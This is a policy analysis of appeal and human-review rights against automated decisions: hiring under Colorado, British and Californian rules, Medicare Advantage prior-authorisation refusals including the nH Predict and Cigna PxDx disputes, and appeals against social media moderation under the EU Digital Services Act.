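Colorado's law, SB 26-189, requires notice within 30 days of an adverse outcome. A rejected job applicant therefore receives the notice when she has a reason to read it, although an employer that fills the post in three weeks could send it after the new recruit has started. The applicant can then ask for human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

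These words make the right depend on the employer's circumstances. There is a fair argument for them, since a small firm may have nobody free to reconsider hundreds of applications, and a duty it can't perform won't help anyone. But employers are most likely to automate when they have many applicants, and they can then argue that reviewing so many decisions would cost too much. In the example above, an employer would find it hard to call 40 hours of reading unreasonable when its software had saved it more than a thousand hours. It would have a better case at 400 hours, so the right could become weaker as more people used it.

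Colorado proposed rules under its law in August 2026, and a court order has limited enforcement of the law. Job applicants there therefore can't yet be sure how much human review they would get, or whether the state could make an employer provide it.

| | Britain | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| When she learns of the machine | With the rejection, under the draft guidance | Before the employer uses it | Within 30 days of the rejection |
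| Human review | On request | If the employer offers an appeal in place of an opt-out | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| How an employer can avoid giving a review | By having a human take a meaningful part in the decision | By meeting the three-part test, offering an opt-out, or using the hiring exception | By showing that review would not be commercially reasonable |

### If the reviewer agrees with the machine

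Suppose the applicant reads the notice, sends in her dates and asks for a human reviewer, who looks at the score of 41 and confirms the rejection without opening her CV.

In Britain the rejection stands. Article 22C entitles her to only one human intervention, and it comes from the employer. She can complain to the employer, which must handle complaints about its use of personal data under the 2025 Act, and then to the ICO. Her best argument would be that the review was token, since under the draft guidance the reviewer should consider what she sent. To prove it she would need the record of the review, which the employer holds if it kept one. The Uber drivers had the same difficulty, and it took them two and a half years and an appeal court to overcome it.

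A reviewer in California who ignored the applicant's dates would also have broken the rules, which require him to consider what she supplies. She could complain to the state's privacy regulator, but that would not get her the job. In Colorado she would first have to establish how thorough a review was commercially reasonable, which nobody can say with much confidence until the rules are final.

Winning the appeal might not get her the job either. The British time limit is a month even for a simple case, and the call centre may have filled the vacancy within a fortnight. Article 22C does not require an employer to keep a post open during a review, so the reviewer could agree within the deadline that she has five years' experience and only invite her to apply again. This is less of a problem with loans, because a lender that finds it wrongly refused one can usually still lend the money.

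## Refusals of care by US health insurers

An older American whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment has much stronger formal appeal rights than a rejected job applicant. If she belongs to Medicare Advantage and the insurer upholds its refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an outside reviewer. Most people who appeal win, but patients and their doctors leave nearly nine in ten refusals unchallenged.

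Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. More than half its members are in Medicare Advantage, where a private insurer provides their benefits. The government pays the insurer a set sum for each member, so the insurer has a reason to refuse both wasteful treatment and treatment the patient needs.

### From the request to the last appeal

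Suppose an 82-year-old man has had surgery for a broken hip, and his hospital doctor wants to send him to a skilled nursing facility for a few weeks of daily nursing and physiotherapy. His insurer will almost certainly require prior authorisation, which means it must approve the stay in advance. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that 95% of members are in plans that require it for these stays.

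The hospital sends the insurer a request with the patient's clinical notes. The insurer, or a contractor working for it, compares the notes with Medicare's coverage criteria. Since January 2026 the insurer has had seven days to answer, or 72 hours if the case is urgent. Software may help sort the requests, but federal rules require a physician or another suitably qualified professional to review any refusal on medical grounds.

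If the insurer refuses, he or his doctor can appeal through up to five levels:

1. The insurer reconsiders the request, using a physician who took no part in the first decision. It has 30 days, or 72 hours if waiting could endanger his health.
2. If the insurer upholds its refusal, it must send the case to an independent review entity, even if he doesn't ask.
3. An administrative law judge can hear the case if enough money is at stake.
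4. The Medicare Appeals Council can review the judge's decision.
5. A federal court can review the council's, again above a minimum sum.

This is more than Article 22 of the GDPR offers, because a different, independent person must reconsider the case on the first appeal.

A patient who is already in the nursing facility has a separate, faster appeal if the insurer decides to stop paying. He gets written notice at least two days before his cover ends, and has until noon on the day before it ends to ask an independent body to review the decision. A patient on strong painkillers may therefore have about a day to read the notice, understand it and act.

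### What happened to 53 million requests

The latest full set of figures, for 2024, comes from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The numbers of appeals and reversals below are calculated from its percentages.

| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Refused, fully or partly | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
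| Appealed to the insurer | about 470,000 | 11.5% of refusals |
| Overturned, fully or partly | about 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |

These figures include every refusal, whether or not software was involved, so they measure how people use an appeal system more than how well any algorithm works.

Figures for 2025 do not include the share of people who appealed. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that six large insurers refused 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the refusals they reconsidered. The 67% is not directly comparable with the earlier 80.7%, because it covers fewer insurers, leaves out urgent requests and weights each insurer by its membership.

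Refusal rates are also a poor way to compare insurers. In 2024 UnitedHealth, the largest, refused 12.8% of requests, and Humana, the second largest, refused 5.8%. But Humana received 2.2 requests per member and UnitedHealth 1.0, so both issued about 13 refusals per 100 members. An insurer can lower its refusal rate by requiring approval for more of the care that it always approves.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

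When insurers reverse four refusals in five, it is tempting to conclude that four refusals in five are wrong. The 2024 figures don't support that. Insurers changed about 380,000 of 4.1 million refusals, or 9.3%. Another 88.5% went unappealed, and the figures contain no verdict on those at all. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every refusal that survived an appeal was right, then:

share of all refusals that were wrong = 9.3% + 88.5% × share of unappealed refusals that were wrong

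| If this share of unappealed refusals was wrong | Then this share of all refusals was wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 40% | 45% |
| 80.7% | 81% |
| 100% | 98% |

The overturn rate is 80.7% in every row. It equals the error rate only if the cases that weren't appealed were as strong as those that were. They were probably weaker, because doctors are more likely to spend time on appeals they think they will win.

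There is some evidence that many strong cases still go unappealed. The share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed refusals throughout that period. If people had already been appealing most of the strong cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have succeeded noticeably less often. This evidence is only suggestive, because the mix of requests may have changed over those years.

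A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was a mistake. In *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*, Connole (2026) reports that Chris Bond, a spokesperson for the insurers' trade body AHIP, says doctors' offices often supply information on appeal that was missing from the original request. KFF accepts that missing documents could explain some reversals. An insurer that refuses a request because the physiotherapist's report is missing, then approves it when the report arrives, may have followed the rules both times. But it could have spared the patient the wait by phoning to ask for the report.

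Insurers may also reverse refusals for tactical reasons. An insurer's official quality rating falls if it upholds a refusal and the independent reviewer disagrees. KFF suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals might prefer to grant the ones it gets. If so, an insurer with a high overturn rate could have a policy of refusing often and backing down when challenged.

Figures on care after a hospital stay show how hard it is to separate these explanations. The inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG) examined requests made to 19 insurers in June 2024 in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) and a companion report. These insurers covered about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95 appealed SNF admission denials* (2026).

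| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals won | Refusals reversed, as a share of all refusals | Average Medicare payment per stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | $43,000 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | $24,000 |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | $16,000 |

(The payments are for traditional Medicare in 2023, and the fifth column multiplies the third by the fourth.)

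The overturn rates of 95% and 36% differ much more than the shares of all refusals that insurers reversed, which were 17% and 13% respectively. Perhaps people appeal nursing refusals only when the mistake is obvious, or insurers don't think a $16,000 stay is worth contesting an appeal over. Nursing refusals may also be worse, as the inspector suspects. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that overturn rates also varied by insurer, ranging for rehabilitation from 14% at one to 86% at another.

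Checking a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed, gives a better estimate of how often insurers are wrong. For a 2022 report by the inspector general, physicians re-examined a sample of refusals from one week of June 2019 and found that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed refusals that year, about six times that error rate. The sample was small and is now old, but 13% is still a lot. Only about 6% of refusals in 2019 were reversed, so even if every reversal had corrected a real mistake, roughly half of the mistakes would have stood.

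Some members of Congress want to penalise insurers whose refusals are overturned on appeal too often. An insurer could avoid the penalty by upholding more refusals, and automatic independent review would catch only some of these. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, suggests in Connole's article that insurers should have to explain each reversal. The explanations would at least distinguish reversals due to missing reports from those due to bad decisions.

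### Why so few people appeal

An earlier KFF survey found that many people, including Medicare members, were confused by their insurance coverage and didn't know how to file an appeal, according to *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorizations Surge Amid New CMS Rules and Legislative Reforms*, a blog post by the billing company Sunknowledge.

Other patients know they can appeal but can't face doing it. "Appealing an insurance issue is taxing on a good day," Yaver told Connole, and people dealing with a refusal are usually already under strain. She adds that patients with cognitive decline find it especially hard to appeal, and that relatives may have to do it for them, while new to the system and in the middle of a family crisis. Huq's worry that confident and well-off people will file most appeals is stronger here, because the people with the most at stake are often the sickest.

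Delay also discourages people from appealing. An initial refusal delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, and many members pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital. The Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, calls the appeals system "daunting" and lists the alternatives as finding another treatment, paying for the care, or going without. A family that can get a parent home and hire some help may reasonably prefer this to appealing.

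These explanations are plausible, but they rest on a survey and expert opinion, which don't show how many appeals each obstacle prevents. They also can't be the whole explanation. In 2024 people appealed 19.9% of refusals by CVS and 1.6% of those by Kaiser, and differences in how ill or confused their members are seem unlikely to account for a twelvefold gap. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and contracts with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may settle disagreements informally or be less inclined to challenge it. Doctors can also appeal on a patient's behalf, so a busy doctor's office may decide whether to appeal before the patient hears of the refusal. Some refusals also go unappealed because they were correct.

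### An appeal won too late

If the insurer stops paying for two women's nursing care on the same day, both might win their appeals six weeks later. The first woman's family paid for her to stay, and they get their money back. The second woman's family couldn't afford it, so she went home without physiotherapy. The decision in her favour gives her very little, because by then she may have recovered anyway, or she may have lost strength that she will never regain.

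KFF points out that care approved on appeal may still come too late to avoid harm to a patient's health. An overturn rate would count such an appeal as successful. The 72-hour limit for urgent appeals therefore matters more to many patients than the three upper levels of appeal combined, provided that someone asks for it.

### What nH Predict does

The best-known dispute over software in these decisions concerns nH Predict, a tool owned by naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary. It compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care the patient should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

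One of the patients behind the lawsuit, Gene Lokken, was a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. He and a second patient, Dale Tetzloff, both appealed and lost, according to McKnight's, a trade publication for nursing homes. Both men found the appeals process without trouble, but their claim is that it reached the wrong decision.

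Their estates sued in November 2023. In the *Class Action Complaint* (2023), they allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to override patients' own doctors, knowing that it had a 90% error rate and that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. No court has found either number to be true.

The 90% figure also has the problem described above because, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the plaintiffs based it on the share of challenged refusals that were reversed. By the plaintiffs' own figures, patients appeal 20 of every 10,000 refusals and win 18 of those appeals, but nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong. The plaintiffs' 0.2% appeal rate is far below KFF's 11.5% for Medicare Advantage as a whole and the inspector's 18% for nursing facilities, though the three figures may not all measure the same thing.

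According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news outlet STAT reported that internal documents set staff a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the tool projected. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that employees who missed the target risked discipline. For a patient with a projected stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. If the goal applied to the average over hundreds of patients, it would leave more room for exceptions, but employees would still have to offset stays that were longer than projected with shorter ones.

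### UnitedHealth's answer

UnitedHealth says that people make the decisions. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson for UnitedHealth's Optum division, who told Becker's that the tool is "used as a guide" to the care a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, physiotherapists and similar professionals) work with patients and facilities. They can approve care but can't refuse it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, one of about 122 physicians reviews the patient's records and decides.

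This arrangement is sensible, and the description of it could be accurate even if the reported target also existed. Coordinators choose which cases go to the physicians. If their managers judge them against the tool's projection, they have a reason to refer a patient when her projected days run out, so the software prompts the physician's review. An organisation chart doesn't show whether the software also anchors the physician's judgement, leading him to decide differently than he would without it.

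The inspector general's findings are better evidence about naviHealth than about nH Predict. NaviHealth handled half of the requests for admission to nursing facilities in the June 2024 data and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves. Insurers overturned 97% of its refusals on appeal. But these were requests to enter a facility, and the lawsuit is about patients whose cover ended after admission. NaviHealth also refused 73% of requests for long-term hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation, as Becker's reports in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. According to evidence in the lawsuit, it doesn't use nH Predict for either, so those refusals must have another cause.

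### Where the case stands

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had said in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. If software made them instead, the company may have broken that promise. The plaintiffs can't rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, so their case for a human decision depends on the wording of those documents.

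The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) then required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the nH Predict tool works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company assessed and paid its care coordinators. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The order did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, but it cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The company started using the contractor and the tool together, so it is unclear from the increase which was responsible.

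In Elkins (2026), *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the magistrate judge gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected members. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. UnitedHealth denies the claims, and in the *Joint Status Report* (2025) it also reserved the right to argue that the plaintiffs hadn't exhausted the compulsory appeal process. If that argument succeeded, the difficulty of appealing would protect the insurer both because few people appeal and because those who gave up partway through couldn't sue.

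### Doctors who signed refusals in batches

Doctors at Cigna, another large insurer, did sign the refusals. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that a system called PxDx compared claims with a list of approved diagnoses for each test or procedure and passed the mismatches to company doctors, who could reject them in batches without opening a patient's file. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

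At that speed, 300,000 claims take 100 hours of doctors' time. Reading each one for ten minutes would take 50,000 hours. The lender's employee, with 90 seconds for each refusal, has 75 times as long as these doctors spend on a claim.

Cigna disputes this, saying that PxDx is a simple way to speed up payment for common, fairly low-cost procedures, and that nobody goes without care because of it, since the check comes after treatment. That timing does distinguish PxDx from nH Predict. But a patient whose claim fails may still get a bill, and Cigna doesn't explain in its reply what a doctor contributes in 1.2 seconds. A doctor's signature suggests that someone with medical training looked at the case. If the rule is good enough to apply without judgement, Cigna could have let the software apply it and told patients so.

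Plan members are suing Cigna in California. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October 2026 they asked the court to let them represent three million people. The court has not yet decided whether Cigna's process was unlawful.

### Rules on who decides

Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances, including her medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. Insurers also can't apply stricter criteria than traditional Medicare does. Under guidance from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, an insurer may use software like nH Predict to predict how long a patient will stay, but can't end her care based on the prediction alone.

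The word "alone" creates the same problem as "solely" in Article 22, because an insurer can comply by having a physician look at the prediction and the notes, and still end care on the predicted day.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, sets stricter requirements for the human reviewer. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and that person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. Signing a batch of unopened files would clearly violate this requirement. But the Act, like the state's rules on automated decisions, sets no minimum time per case. It also applies only to insurers that California regulates. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage, so the Act would probably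 not have helped Gene Lokken even if he had lived in California.

The federal government has also begun to test AI screening in traditional Medicare, which it runs directly and which has rarely required prior authorisation. On 1 January 2026 CMS launched the WISeR pilot in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. In the pilot, technology companies use AI and other tools to screen requests for services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes for chronic wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. CMS says that a licensed clinician must make any final decision that a request fails Medicare's requirements.

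The choice of services is reasonable, since a few days' delay usually matters less to a patient waiting for a nerve stimulator than to one waiting to leave hospital. The payment scheme is more worrying, because CMS pays the companies according to how much spending they prevent. They therefore earn more when they refuse more, and they employ the clinicians who sign the refusals.

Appeals may be a weak check on the pilot's screening. In 2022 patients and providers appealed only 6.4% of refusals under traditional Medicare's existing prior authorisation schemes, and won 28.7% of those appeals. This success rate is far below Medicare Advantage's, but the services and reviewers differ, so the gap doesn't show that traditional Medicare's refusals were better. CMS has since changed how it reports appeals, and KFF could not produce comparable figures for 2023 or 2024. To learn how often the pilot's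 screening is wrong, CMS would need independent doctors to re-examine a random sample of the pilot's refusals, as the inspector general did for Medicare Advantage.

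## Appeals against social media moderation

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counted 630 million decisions against posts, adverts and accounts by the eight largest social media platforms in the EU in the second half of 2025 alone. By comparison, Medicare Advantage insurers decided about 53 million requests in all of 2024. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, people who object to a moderation decision can complain to the platform and then go to an outside body. The platform must not leave the complaint entirely to software.

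### Notice, complaint and outside review

In December 2025 a photographer in Czechia challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude. The photographer had blurred both nipples, as Facebook's owner, Meta, requires. An outside body recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or restricts content must send the user a statement of reasons. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that the statement must be clear and specific, and must cite the law or platform rule behind the decision. The statement must also disclose any use of automation and tell the user how to appeal. Platforms send a copy, without personal details, to a public database.

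Article 20 lets users complain to the platform for free. If the complaint shows that the decision was unjustified, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Either way, it must give a reasoned answer and mention the outside bodies. The key requirement, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, is that suitably qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints and that the platform takes them "not solely on the basis of automated means".

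Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act applies whether or not software made the first decision. But the "supervision" it requires is vague, and it is debatable whether one employee overseeing a batch of a thousand complaints would be enough.

Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, count nine such bodies in eight countries. The platform pays for the procedure, and users normally pay nothing, though Hungary's body charges a nominal fee. Decisions should take no more than 90 days. They don't bind the platform, which only has to engage with the body in good faith, but the user can still go to court.

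People who reported someone else's post can use the same procedure to appeal if the platform leaves the post up. A platform that restores a post to please its author may wrong the person who reported it.

Most disputes concern a platform's own rules. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' terms rather than the law. Appeals Centre Europe therefore asks whether a platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions for human rights. The photographer could win by showing that the picture complied with Meta's nudity policy, but would have found it harder to argue that the policy was too strict.

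### How much of the moderation is automated

The share of the 630 million decisions that software made alone can't be determined, because the platforms classify their decisions differently. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none that way, although their transparency reports describe extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual and reported making almost all of them on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

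The totals in the platforms' transparency reports also differ from those in the public database. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against users' content for breaking its terms, while the database contains 170,000. TikTok reported 259 million such actions and sent the database 169 million.

These discrepancies matter to users as well as researchers. If the statements Facebook sends its users have the same gap as its database entries, someone whose post was removed by software may think an employee has already reviewed it, and so underestimate the value of complaining.

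### Complaints to the platform

In the act's first two years, users complained to platforms about 165 million decisions, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. The Commission presents this as a success for users, but it also means that platforms often didn't stand by their original decisions when users objected.

The reversal rate seems to have been higher in the second half of 2025. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard's tally of the platforms' published files, covers 45.3 million complaints with a reported outcome. Platforms wholly or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of these cases. Online shops raise that average; SHEIN, for instance, reversed 93.5%. Among social media platforms, TikTok reversed 46.2% of 15.4 million, Snapchat 11.8% of about 131,000, and YouTube 9.6% of 7 million.

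YouTube may make better initial decisions, or its reviewers may be harder to persuade. Its users also have more reason to hesitate before complaining. Article 23 lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly file manifestly unfounded complaints, and YouTube made 1.5 million of the 1.65 million such suspensions across all the platforms in six months. Some users do file unfounded complaints, and suspending them gives reviewers more time for everyone else. But YouTube also decides which complaints are unfounded, so a reviewer who upholds removals too readily could cause people with valid complaints to be suspended.

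The reversal rate is a poor measure of how often platforms make mistakes, although Maynard calls it the closest thing in the data to a self-graded error rate. TikTok reversed 7.1 million decisions, which was 46.2% of complaints but under 3% of the 259 million actions in its report. Most of the other actions drew no complaint.

TikTok also reported that 97.6% of its automated systems' actions were correct. If that held for all 259 million actions, about 6.2 million were mistakes, which is fewer than the 7.1 million decisions it reversed. Some of the reversed decisions were probably decisions to leave up reported posts, which aren't counted in the 259 million. TikTok's reviewers may also have restored posts that did break the rules, or the 97.6% figure may be too high. Without an independent check of a random sample, outsiders can't tell which explanation matters most.

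### Minutes per complaint

TikTok's complaint and staffing figures give a rough idea of how long a reviewer can spend on each case. Social Media Today reports that TikTok had 3,738 moderators covering the EU in the first half of 2026, 64 more than in the previous half-year. TikTok therefore had 3,674 in the second half of 2025, when it handled 15,411,338 complaints, or about 4,200 per moderator.

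The calculation needs some assumptions:

- a person looks at every complaint;
- only these 3,674 moderators handle complaints;
- each works 800 hours in the half-year, which is about 23 weeks of 35 hours.

The time available is then:

3,674 moderators × 800 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 15,411,338 complaints = 11.4 minutes per complaint

This would be quite generous, but it assumes that moderators do nothing else. They also review posts that software or users have flagged, so the real figure depends on how they divide their time.

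| Share of moderators' time spent on complaints | Time per complaint |
|---|---|
| 100% | 11.4 minutes |
| 50% | 5.7 minutes |
| 25% | 2.9 minutes |
| 10% | 69 seconds |
| 5% | 34 seconds |

Even 50% looks too high. If TikTok fully automated 91% of the 169 million decisions in the database, people helped make about 15 million of them, roughly the number of complaints. Moderators must also review many posts that they leave up. A share of 13% would allow 90 seconds per complaint, the same time the lender's employee spent on each refusal in the earlier example.

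The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. TikTok may have other staff for complaints, which would allow more time for each one, while training, meetings and part-time contracts would leave less. If software settles the easy complaints and an employee only supervises, staff could spend much longer on each of the rest, but TikTok would then be relying on a loose reading of Article 20.

A reviewer can decide some appeals in a minute. One user in the Netherlands lost a TikTok account over a post praising someone for throwing a brick into an apartment, and a reviewer could understand that post almost at once. Hate speech in Slovak slang, or a joke that depends on recent news, takes longer and requires a reviewer who knows the language and the country.

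The number of moderators has also fallen. TikTok had 6,354 covering the EU in October 2024, enough for nearly 20 minutes per complaint on the same assumptions. Drecksler (2026) reports that Meta cut its EU moderators from about 7,700 in March 2026 to roughly 5,900 by August, in line with its plan to shift the work to AI systems. First decisions may not get worse if the software has improved, but fewer people are available to review complaints about it.

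More time also helps little if the reviewer learns nothing new. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes the European Commission's preliminary finding, in October 2025, that Meta's appeals system made it hard for users to explain their disagreement or supply evidence. Meta denies breaking the law. According to The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* (2025), the company said it had changed its appeals process since the Digital Services Act came into force and was confident the changes met EU requirements.

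### Disputes taken outside

Very few users take a complaint beyond the platform. Maynard counts 14,989 outside disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Some users will have accepted the platform's answer, but others may not have known they had another option. A network of dispute bodies asked TikTok in July 2025 to direct users to them more clearly. According to Appeals Centre Europe, a founding member of the network, TikTok replied that it expected to make changes by the end of the year, but didn't answer a follow-up in December.

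Of the 7,770 disputes decided outside the platforms, 85.5% went against the platform. Maynard suggests two possible reasons: stronger cases are more likely to get this far, and platforms are too lenient when they review their own decisions. Another possible reason is that platforms often don't defend the case.

If a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may decide for the user by default. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it made about 10,300 decisions, of which 7,378 were defaults. Platforms lost 88% of all cases if defaults are counted as losses, and 59% of the 2,907 cases in which someone reviewed the content.

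Even the 59% combines very different disputes:

| What the user wanted | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overturned | Decided by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post left up | Over 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| Return of a removed post | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Return of a suspended account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |

(The last default figure is what remains after subtracting the other two from the total, and includes a few pages and groups.)

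The first row is the largest because a reviewer can see a reported post that is still online without the platform's help. Once a platform has removed a post or closed an account, it usually has the only copy, so the people who have lost the most are the least likely to get an independent review.

Campaign groups also submit many of the disputes about posts left up. Three groups submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases and won 68% of them. The groups look for posts that seem to break the rules, so their success shows that platforms miss a lot of hate speech, but not what share of it they miss.

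User Rights, a German dispute body, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, and in 72.1% of those that included a substantive legal review. Two of its staff co-wrote the article by Eder and colleagues with a company that sells moderation software, so both organisations have an interest in a larger role for outside review. Dispute bodies also earn fees from cases that users bring, so they have some reason to want a reputation as places where users win. Their decisions may still be right, but a second body could usefully re-examine a sample.

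Before any ruling, User Rights passes the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. Platforms reversed their decisions at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases, although the rate was over half at one platform and about 2% at another. The explanation may have included something the first reviewer didn't know, or the platform may have given the case to someone with more time. A platform's internal complaint process could also let users explain their case and give reviewers more time.

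A ruling for the user may not change the outcome. Outcomes matched the recommendations of User Rights, a dispute body, in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta. Those figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, which makes platforms look slightly better than they should. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and under 7% at Meta.

### Closed accounts

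When a platform closes an account, its owner can lose contacts, photographs and an income at once. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about suspensions in June 2025, and these quickly became its largest category. By March 2026 the Centre had received more than 14,000 requests, of which over 5,000 were within its remit.

Over 4,600 of the eligible disputes concerned Facebook and Instagram, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find it, even though the user had given the agreed identifying details. In other cases they sent only the short biography from the user's profile, or argued that suspensions for repeated violations fell outside Article 21.

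Platforms have a partial excuse for this. The dispute body asks for the last post that broke the rules, but platforms had closed most of these accounts under their account policies. If a platform closes an account because it thinks the owner lied about being old enough to join, there may be no offending post to send, though the platform could still send whatever evidence it relied on.

If the platform doesn't supply evidence for a suspension, Appeals Centre Europe decides for the account's owner by default, but the account stays closed unless the platform chooses to reopen it. Users write to the centre about this every week. The centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it could examine, but that rate can't be applied to the other 5,000 suspensions, because platforms may have supplied evidence mainly where they had a good case.

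TikTok suspended the account of a user in Romania for hate speech, but the dispute body found that the user's post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok accepted the body's recommendation to restore the post and cancel the account penalty. The decisive step, sending the post to the reviewer, came about two months after the user filed the dispute.

Other users cannot use the procedure at all. Hungary's dispute body turned away people whose accounts had been suspended after a hack, because it could not identify a separate decision for them to challenge. These users need to reach staff who can check who owns the account.

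Article 12 of the act should help, since it requires a contact point that does not "solely rely on automated tools", according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*. But writing to an employee is of limited use if that employee can't reopen an account, and the quoted rule doesn't require that the employee have that power.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* estimates that around 91% of its enforcement actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct worldwide at the end of June 2026, which implies that roughly one in eleven or twelve was a mistake. The estimate isn't specific to closed accounts. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* says that the board, which Meta created to review its moderation, will examine Meta's approach to disabling accounts for the first time.

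### Whether a person should have to decide

The case for Article 20's rule is that a platform should not be able to close a complaint by running the same software again. A program that mistakes a breast cancer leaflet for pornography will probably repeat the mistake on appeal, while a person may see it at once. The platform also has to put qualified staff in charge who can answer for the result.

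That responsibility means little if the reviewer has 34 seconds and no explanation from the user. The rule also may not make the process seem fairer to users, since none of the appeal designs in Vaccaro and colleagues' experiment did.

A better second check might therefore have people review fewer complaints. Suppose a platform has 100,000 complaints and 2,000 hours of reviewers' time, which allows 72 seconds per complaint. If reviewers working at that speed are right 70% of the time, they decide 70,000 complaints correctly.

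Alternatively, the platform could use a second program, built separately from the first, to settle the 80,000 clearest complaints, leaving reviewers six minutes for each of the other 20,000. If the program and the reviewers are both right 80% of the time, the platform decides 80,000 of the 100,000 complaints correctly.

All of these accuracy figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how accurate the second program is. If it has learned the same mistakes as the first and is right only 60% of the time, the total falls to 64,000, which is worse than having people rush through everything. The two approaches do equally well when the second program is right 67.5% of the time. A platform could find out whether its program is above or below that level by having careful reviewers decide a random sample of complaints without seeing either program's answer.

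Article 20 appears to prohibit the second approach even where it would correct more errors, because software alone would decide 80,000 complaints. Lawmakers could allow it for platforms that publish the results of such a test, with an independent auditor choosing the sample. Without that condition, relaxing the rule would mainly save platforms money, since they could automate decisions on complaints and then cut the reviewers as well.

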